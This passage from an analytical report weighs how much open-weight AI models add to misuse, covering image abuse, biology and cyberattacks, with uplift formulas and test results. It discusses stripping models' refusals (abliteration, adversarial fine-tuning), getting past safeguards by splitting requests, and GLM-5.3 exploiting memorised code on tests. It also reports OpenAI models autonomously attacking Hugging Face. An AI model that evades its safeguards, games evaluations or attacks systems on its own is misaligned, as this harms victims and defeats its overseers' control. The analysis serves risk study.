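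Nobody knows whether a tenfold increase is realistic. The most likely newcomers are people who already want to kill strangers and now use other weapons, and Binder calls for more research on why attackers choose one weapon over another. The database averages about eight attacks and attempts a year with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. If biology became the easiest option, some of those attackers might switch to it, along with some who now use guns or bombs. That could multiply the number of biological attempts several times, but it would still be far below the number of people who visit a single nudify site in a day.

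A rise in attempts would also be easier to notice than a rise in successes, because attempts are more frequent and many fail in ways that the police discover. There is no sign of such a rise so far. The database has not recorded more than ten events in any year since 2017, counting abandoned and foiled plots, but its figures stop in mid-2024, well before the models that Anthropic thinks may give significant help to people with basic technical training.

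## Whether closed services refuse

The fourth proposed feature is what people can do without the open model. An open model adds the most ability when the best alternative refuses the task. If a closed service will do the job just as well, the open model offers privacy and perhaps a lower price, but hardly any new ability.

### What a refusal does to uplift

Suppose someone tries a closed service first. Let r be the chance that it refuses and the person can't get round the refusal, and c the chance of success when it complies. Let q be the chance of success with other available tools, such as a photo editor or a search engine. Without an open model, the person succeeds with probability (1 − r) × c + r × q.

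Now add an open model that succeeds with probability k, which is better than q but no better than c. The person needs it only after a refusal, so the probability becomes (1 − r) × c + r × k. Subtracting one from the other gives

**uplift = r × (k − q)**

How much an open model increases misuse depends on how often the closed model refuses and how much better the open model is than the tools left after a refusal, not on the closed model's own ability.

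Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed service blocks 90 per cent of requests for fake nudes, and that an open model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and older software 40 per cent. The open model raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, but only for the blocked requests, so its overall uplift is 45 points. If a closed text model blocks 5 per cent of requests to find flaws in code, and an open model succeeds 60 per cent of the time and older tools 30 per cent, then the uplift is 1.5 points.

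The formula also covers people who would never ask a closed service because they don't want the provider to see the request. For them r is in effect 1, whatever the service allows.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and ran it only on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit images from the training data and used other techniques to prevent the model from generating photorealistic faces of real people. The service also blocked requests containing explicit terms or famous names, checked the finished pictures and suspended users who kept trying to make prohibited images.

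Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who compared the two releases that autumn, knew of no clear case in which anyone had got DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive images. Reddit users described trying to make pornography with it, failing, and often losing their accounts. Other researchers did later get some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make fakes of particular people. (Casper worked on both papers, so they are not independent.)

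Stable Diffusion came out less than five months after the guarded model. Stability AI planned to release its weights on 22 August 2022 to people who had applied for access, but they leaked a few days earlier. The model came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, none of which could stop misuse by someone running it at home. Within weeks Reddit had banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography.

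Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were also trained on different data, so open weights can't be credited with the whole difference. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion on web images that included a good deal of pornography. If OpenAI had published DALL-E 2's weights, users could have switched off every check outside the model, but they would still have had a model trained on very few explicit pictures.

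OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a separate test of the training data's effect. The company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on filtered images and one on the unfiltered set. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, though OpenAI gives no figures. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI set the filter so strictly that it removed about 5 per cent of the training images, most of them harmless. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is easier than making it forget.

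### What Stable Diffusion 2 can separate

Stable Diffusion 2 comes closest to a test of the two causes, because Stability AI published its weights but filtered its training data. A model that has learned to depict both children and sexual content can combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the filtering on Discord by writing, "You can't have children and NSFW [sexual] content in an open model".

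Kamachee and colleagues' counts on Civitai leave the size of the filter's effect very uncertain. Adapted models tagged as sexual fell from 37,075 for version 1.x to 186 for 2.x, a factor of about 200. Other adapted models also became scarce, and the drop specific to sexual content is a factor of only about 2.5. But some people left version 2 because of the filter, so its true effect lies between 2.5 and 200.

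The filter did not remove the ability completely. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 made fewer sexual images than 1.5 when requests used explicit words, but that some requests with only artistic vocabulary still produced them. According to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), Stability AI used a strict filter to train 2.0, then continued training with a much more lenient one for 2.1. Kamachee and colleagues' counts combine both versions as 2.x, so they can't show how much the filter's strictness mattered.

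Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the written request. OpenAI had trained the old one on data with, in Mostaque's words, "loads of celebrities", and the new one recognized far fewer. Mostaque attributed the loss of sexual content to the cleaned data, and the model's trouble with celebrities and artists' styles to the new encoder, as Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. Both changes made it harder to create sexual fakes of famous people.

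The most serious problem with the test is that the unfiltered version 1.5 remained free to download, so few people needed to train sexual content back into version 2. Mostaque told critics that they could do so, and a group called Unstable Diffusion was planning to raise money for unrestricted models. If version 2 had been the only open model, some people would surely have retrained it. As few as 2,804 people supplied all of Civitai's celebrity models, so a barrier that stops most individuals may delay a community by only a few months.

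The low sexual use of version 2 therefore doesn't show that a filter would have kept working if no unfiltered model had been available. DALL-E 2's clean record is probably due to both its data and its closed weights, but nobody can now work out how much each contributed.

### Grok as the reverse test

If refusals kept misuse low on closed services, a closed service that doesn't refuse should see mass misuse. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, was such a case around New Year 2026.

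On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, users of X, xAI's social network, got a feature for altering real photographs. They could ask Grok's public account to change a picture, and it posted the result publicly. Two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. From 31 December to 8 January Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

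The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, each estimated how many of these were sexualised. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports both estimates.

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
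| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000. That is 65 per cent, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children and scaled that up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.

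The definitions matter more. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include an image made by someone who asked Grok to edit their own photograph to show them on a beach in swimming trunks. The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. Its article doesn't give the criteria for "sexual".

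A third analysis supports the lower figure. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Fifty-three per cent contained people in minimal attire, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. That is about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the *Times*'s 41 per cent, though most of the images were made before the period the *Times* covered. However, the *Times*'s total averages about 8,300 sexualised images an hour, more than the 7,751 that a researcher cited by Kamachee and colleagues found in the worst hour.

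AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) points out that CCDH did not say how many images Grok made without the consent of the people in them, and the *Times* gives no such figure either. Many were clearly made without consent, since women complained publicly and the feature's attraction was altering other people's photographs. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a narrower count by Copyleaks, an AI detection company, of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. CCDH's total for all sexualised images comes to about 190 a minute. The true rate of abuse is probably between the two, because Copyleaks counted only the images it saw and CCDH's total includes images that nobody minded.

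The estimates also cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, not images that people made in Grok's app or on its website. They do not measure how many people would otherwise have used a nudify app.

Even so, the episode shows that misuse on this scale doesn't require open weights. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were mostly more explicit and took more work than a bikini edit, so the comparison is better evidence about the number of users than about harm.

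Later events are better evidence, because Grok's abilities presumably stayed much the same while the rules changed. Around 8 January, X limited making images with Grok to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still made images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app and website still made sexual content in private.

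Refusal doesn't explain the whole fall. The first limit was a charge, which also tied each request to a payment. The novelty was wearing off, and several governments had begun investigations. Grok also differed from DALL-E 2 in more than its willingness to comply, because it was part of a large social network whose owner was advertising the feature. A reluctant user faces fewer obstacles when they can type a reply under a classmate's photograph than when they have to use an obscure website.

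### Offenders who won't use a closed service

On the dark web, by contrast, IWF analysts saw people who trade child abuse images advising each other against cloud services, meaning models that run on a company's computers, such as xAI's Grok Imagine. The offenders worried about surveillance, how long companies keep data, and police tracing requests back to them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to make abuse images with these services.

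In January 2026 one offender posted 16 images to a dark-web forum and claimed they were made with Grok Imagine, which IWF could not verify. Three of the images met the legal threshold for abuse images, in the least severe of the three British categories. Grok takes less skill to use than an open model, but other users of such forums seemed largely uninterested in it because they thought it would get them arrested.

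A closed service is no use to these people even when it complies with their requests. They put up with installing and adapting an open model because it leaves no record with a company. So making Grok refuse every request would have changed little on those forums, but publishing its weights might have had a large effect.

The evidence is biased toward careful offenders because it comes from people who discuss tracing on hidden forums. CyberTipline reports of attempts to generate abuse material on companies' own services show that many offenders are less careful.

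Refusal matters most for casual users, while privacy matters most for committed ones. A teenager who is curious about making a fake nude of a classmate will often stop at the first obstacle. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although anyone determined could still find the pirated copies. The comparison is imperfect because film fans had a legal substitute and people who want fake nudes of a classmate don't, but it suggests that small obstacles change the behaviour of people who don't care very much.

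Open image models gave committed offenders and casual users the private tools they had lacked. Committed offenders used the models directly, while most casual users used nudify apps that other people had built on them.

### Why refusals mattered less for text

At least until 2025, closed text models refused less often where refusing would have made a difference, because honest programmers make many of the same requests as attackers. On the hacking exercises in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's closed model o3 refused 0.7 per cent of the time. The exercises were contest puzzles with a legitimate purpose, so a model might refuse to help with a real attack more often, but an attacker can usually present a real attack as a contest puzzle.

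Closed text models were more capable than open ones, and users could get past their refusals by persuading them to comply or by splitting a harmful request into parts that looked harmless. Attackers had little reason to download an open model because the closed models' refusals seldom stopped them.

Biology fits this account less well. Participants in RAND's 2024 planning study often ran into refusals, and OpenAI's open model, before any tampering, refused so consistently on one set of questions about biological threats that it scored zero. If refusals had been the main barrier in biology, open models with their refusals removed should have made a visible difference. They haven't, and laboratory work explains this better, because it lowers k for a novice whichever model gives the instructions.

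### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's study is the most careful published attempt to measure how much risk one open text model would add. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to turn it into the most dangerous version an outsider could make. It assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

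OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. It then trained one version on biology questions with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles, and compared the results with two baselines.

- **The closed baseline** was o3. For biology OpenAI used an internal version without refusals, to stand for what an attacker could get by tricking the public model. For hacking it used the ordinary version, since that hardly ever refused.
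- **The open baseline** was three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the tampered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests. Neither model made progress in simulated computer networks without hints from OpenAI. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge, and extra security training did little to fix them.

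OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little, which contributed to its decision to release the model. The two baselines support that conclusion to different degrees. Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses amounts to assuming that r is zero. On that assumption, no open model weaker than o3 can add anything, however dangerous it is. The closed baseline is therefore a good measure of gpt-oss's capability, but it doesn't show what the release changed unless o3's refusals in biology had no effect.

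Comparing the release with existing open models avoids this problem. Here q is what an attacker could already do with DeepSeek or Kimi, and k − q is small even if closed services refuse everything. If anything, OpenAI overstated the difference, because it put its own model through hostile training but not its rivals' models. This comparison is the main reason the 2025 release looks defensible.

OpenAI also checked whether limiting the training data had helped. It had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Stability AI's filter had a much larger effect, probably because it removed most of a distinct kind of picture. gpt-oss still had a lot to learn from, because about half of that biology material remained and the subject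 overlaps with ordinary science.

### Many small steps

Each open release also raises the baseline for the next one. OpenAI warns in its study that a series of open releases could push abilities to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump.

An invented example shows why testing each release against the last won't catch a gradual increase in risk. Suppose novices using the best open model finish some dangerous project 1 per cent of the time, and each new release multiplies that chance by 1.2. After ten releases the chance is about 6.2 per cent. A trial would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 1 per cent from 1.2, but only about 200 to tell 1 per cent from 6.2. A trial with a few hundred people in each group would therefore probably miss the increase from each release, even though it could detect the total increase over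 ten.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An open developer can point to closed models that attackers can trick, while a closed developer can point to open models when deciding that stricter refusals would achieve nothing. Each is right about the other, but neither comparison gives a developer a reason to be more cautious.

The remedy is to keep one baseline fixed, such as what people could do in 2022 with the internet and no AI, and to limit the total increase in risk above it. OpenAI recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk, and its own framework has a fixed threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as past that threshold in July 2025, a few weeks before gpt-oss came out. It expected that even small open models might cross the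 threshold if progress continued.

### Tighter closed services

Closed text services have since become stricter. By summer 2025 classifiers screened some of them for dangerous biology, and by November 2026 Anthropic was selling one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

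A closed provider that can't tell a defender's text request from an attacker's by its content can still check who sent it. An open-weight developer can't do this, because everyone downloads the same model.

When closed services become stricter, r rises, and so does the uplift from open models, even if those models have not improved. In the invented example of flaws in code, the open model's uplift was 1.5 points when the closed service blocked 5 per cent of requests. If the service blocks 60 per cent, the uplift is 18 points. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 that open text models added little came mostly from a period when the closed alternative was easier to use, so it is a weak guide to what they will add now.

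How far the gap widens depends on two assumptions in the example. The first is that people can't get round refusals, though determined users have got round most earlier safeguards. The second is that the open model is good enough to be worth using. That depends on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, which IWF's report puts at several months for current systems.

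Strict refusals also hinder legitimate users. A small security team that Fable refuses to help, and that doesn't have access to Mythos, has much the same reason to download an open model as an attacker does.

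## Cyberattacks, where only some of the features are present

Cyberattacks share two of the four features with image misuse. Attackers need no laboratory, and many people make money from breaking into computers. But attack code harms nobody until someone uses it against a system. Free attack tools also existed long before language models, and closed services struggle to tell an attacker from a security tester. If the explanation is right, open text models should have increased cybercrime somewhat by 2025, but far less than open image models increased sexual abuse.

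### How the four features apply

Someone whose code doesn't run can change it and try again, much as the user of an image model can throw away a bad picture. Inside a real network, however, a clumsy attempt can set off an alarm and end the attack.

Demand is high, but most attempts come from experienced criminals. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment channels and marketplaces for attack tools. People who earn a living there already have tools or can buy them, so their chance of success without a model is fairly high. A new model therefore helps them less than it helps the teenagers who use nudify apps, most of whom had never learned Photoshop.

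The model's output is also several steps away from the harm. A criminal who knows of a software flaw still has to get into a victim's system, reach something valuable, avoid notice and turn the access into money. Flaws were not hard to obtain either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the flaws that the most advanced closed models find, without using those models.

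Refusals work badly in this field because attackers and defenders can make the same request, so an attacker only has to leave out the motive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested this on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a known flaw without stating one.

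### Why long chains hid progress until 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described one of its tests, a simulated break-in at a company, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step has the same chance of success and that no step affects the others.

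| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising a model's success rate on single steps from 80 to 90 per cent is a large gain on a test of single skills, but an attacker who relied on the model for every step of a long attack would still fail about 97 times in 100. Going from 95 to 99 per cent is a smaller gain on the test, but it nearly quadruples the number of completed attacks. Real steps aren't equally hard, and a skilled attacker can do the difficult ones by hand, though skilled attackers need a model least.

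This fits the record up to 2025. Even after OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, the model made no progress in simulated networks without hints. It could help with parts of an attack, but attackers could mostly do those already. Saxe similarly argues that no single task is the main limit on cybercrime as a whole, so a tool that helps with one task changes little. Privately run agents that help with many tasks at once, however, could change a great deal.

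### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that need ten years' experience. The other is the simulated network, where the model starts with access to one part and has to work through the rest. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that did about equally well and compared the release dates. CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made one for its successor, GLM-5.3, using a combined index of hacking tests compiled by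 Epoch AI.

| Open model | Test | Closed model that did about as well | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
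| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined index | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than it does open models in general. DeepSeek's model did worse in the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or fails to keep track of a long plan.

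The gap may not have narrowed, since the newer figure of six to seven months falls inside both the 2025 and 2026 ranges. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of a set of hard hacking puzzles, against 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 70 per cent for GPT-5.5. Press coverage had suggested a much smaller gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to both models in agent work at roughly half the running cost.

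Price may matter as much as the lag to criminals who can try repeatedly. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

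Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. With so few tries, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. One success still shows that it can complete the attack, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

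Kimi K3 did worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average.

The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody defends it, noisy behaviour carries no penalty, and its builders deliberately left a route through it. The average step reached is also a poor measure of harm, since an attacker who gets halfway may or may not have anything worth selling.

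Kimi K3 attempted all of this work despite its safeguards. The institutes tested the closed models with their providers' outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. That is the right way to measure capability lag, but criminals using the public versions face those safeguards. If the safeguards block most attack work, an open model that trails a closed one by six months may still be the best tool a criminal can get.

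### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The model's scores suggest that open models have caught up with closed ones at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of spotting and confirming flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4 per cent against 78.0 on turning flaws into working attacks.

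Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests of how well models find flaws. When its researchers planted flaws in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, and that memory would not help it find flaws that were in the code from the start.

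Anthropic researchers drew a more alarming conclusion, that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time and never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the tests by Irregular and the two governments also found weak safeguards on open models.

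The most concrete evidence of uplift comes from Epoch AI. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, an interval called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at about $1,000 in computing per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

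Until recently an attacker needed expertise, time or special access to a closed model to do this, so p0 is low for a beginner and p1 appears high. But the team had spent more than $100,000 building the test environment and trying things out, so a beginner would probably pay more than $1,000. The same approach failed against Chrome after about another $100,000 of spending. The attacker also still has to get people to visit the page and then profit from their files.

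### Recorded flaws and actual attacks

All these results measure what models can do in tests, while harm depends on which flaws attackers use. To take invented figures, if people record 40,000 flaws one year and 90,000 the next, and attackers use 1 per cent of them in both years, the number used rises from 400 to 900.

The number of exploited flaws rises from 400 to 900, even though the share stays steady. That number would still be only a rough guide to harm, because a flaw that criminals used once counts the same as one they used against thousands of companies. Attackers may also first use a flaw long after someone records it. The count also wouldn't separate open models from closed ones, or show how much of the extra exploitation was related to AI.

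People called October 2026 "Black October" because of a run of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and others in the software platform GitLab. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, reported on 23 October that attackers had begun to exploit PHP2Shell. A month earlier, a criminal had used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Such agents can run on open or closed models.

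It is unclear whether any of these attacks involved a self-run open model. Investigators can seldom find out, because a model on the attacker's own machine leaves no logs with a provider. Anthropic could document the AI-assisted campaigns that Saxe cites because the attackers were using its service. Documented cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals use open ones just as often.

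### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued in the early autumn that the danger was exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for more than a month, and the model had roughly the ability that made Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April, but Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with attacks accelerating but no sudden jump in risk.

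Lambert (2026) responded to Black October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it", and accepts that "fine" was a poor word for the expensive, forced change coming in how the industry maintains software. Lambert also gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting disaster, but still objects to stronger warnings, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Lambert uses Epoch AI's Firefox attack to argue that finding a way in is only one of several stages in an attack.

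Lambert's argument is a good reply to anyone who expected collapse within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of a smaller effect. By the rule of three, one month without a catastrophic attack is compatible with a rate of up to three a month. Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool, and nobody can separate the attacks that open models made possible from a total that was already rising. The acceleration Lambert predicts would therefore be hard to distinguish from no effect.

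### Models with their refusals removed

Many people have published versions of open models that no longer refuse requests. One method, called abliteration, removes refusals by changing a small part of the weights. WNYC, a New York public radio station, reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 with that label or a similar one in July 2026.

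Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which by the uploader's own test refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed only one of them. If the two models do much the same thing, the takedown did little to limit what users could do.

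Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that these models are a "natural magnet for the bad guys". He said determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but ready-made versions put such models within everyone's reach. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, replies that the process only turns a model into an "answering machine". 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese article on the dispute, that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, and that Woodward agrees the models are useful to people who investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, since nobody can control a model after its release.

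Both sides may overestimate how much removing refusals helps with hacking. In tests, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all did attack work with their refusals still in place, provided nobody announced a crime. Removing refusals helps people who want to ask openly for ransomware, and it saves them from having to word requests carefully. By contrast, many of the adapted image models on Civitai could do things the original model couldn't, such as reproduce a particular woman's face. The number of abliterated models also doesn't measure how many people use them, let alone how many attacks they are used for.

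### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open models answer that defenders need them too, and Hugging Face became their main example. In July 2026, OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company's systems, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to contain the attack (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the attacking model as GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI at the time.

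The incident is good evidence that an open model can help in a real emergency. A defender might also reasonably prefer one because a security team can run it without sending sensitive data to another company, and no provider can change it, withdraw it or refuse requests in the middle of an attack.

To judge whether Hugging Face needed an open model, one would have to know how well it could have done with a closed model or ordinary security tools. Supporters of openness can't require this comparison for attackers but not for defenders. The attacker here was a closed model, so the case also shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every serious intrusion.

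Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and calls the attempt to keep such models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and focus on securing public and private systems. That advice makes sense if the lag stays at a few months, whatever one thinks of releasing the weights, but it depends on defenders having effective measures they can take in that time.

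### What patching can do

A software attack exploits a flaw in a program, and once the maker releases a fix, everyone who installs it is safe from that attack. Defenders can also use the attackers' tools first, as when a security team runs GLM-5.3 on its own code and repairs the flaws it finds. Closed models with restricted access give some defenders a longer head start. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

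A person targeted with a fake nude can't block the attack by repairing a flaw, as software developers often can. The image model needs only a photograph, and people can't replace their faces or recall every picture that friends have posted. A girl can't protect herself from her classmates by running Stable Diffusion. Platforms can remove an image after it appears, but by then people have seen it, and removing one copy doesn't stop anyone from making another.

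The capability lag matters mainly because it determines how long defenders have to fix flaws before open models can find them. Suppose a closed model finds a batch of flaws, and defenders fix 30 per cent (an invented figure) of the remaining ones each month. After four months 24 per cent would still be open, after seven 8 per cent, and after ten 3 per cent. Cutting the lag from ten months to four would leave attackers more than eight times as many flaws to use.

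The Firefox experiment showed that fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix points to the flaw it repairs. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may not be enough when a model can build an attack in less than two days. But patching worked in this case too. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

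Many devices never get their updates, and patching doesn't protect a clerk who types a password into a convincing fake login page. Defenders against crimes that rely on deception are closer to the position of someone whose photograph is online, although a bank can still block a suspicious payment or ask for a second proof of identity.

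## What the four features predict for more capable text and agent models

The four features fit the record up to 2025, but people knew that record before anyone proposed the features, so a good fit proves little. A fairer test is to apply them to uses of text models whose outcomes are still unknown, and to say in advance which observations would show the explanation is wrong.

### Five uses of text models

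The table gives scores for five uses, for late 2026 and for the more capable models likely by the end of 2027. The scores are judgements based on the evidence about each use, not measurements.

| Use | Is the output itself the harm? | Can people do it without physical work? | Do many people want it? | Do closed services refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive text | Yes, now and later | Yes | Yes | Usually |
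| Fraud | No, but closer once agents hold the conversation | Yes | Yes, mostly professional swindlers | Seldom, though they can ban accounts |
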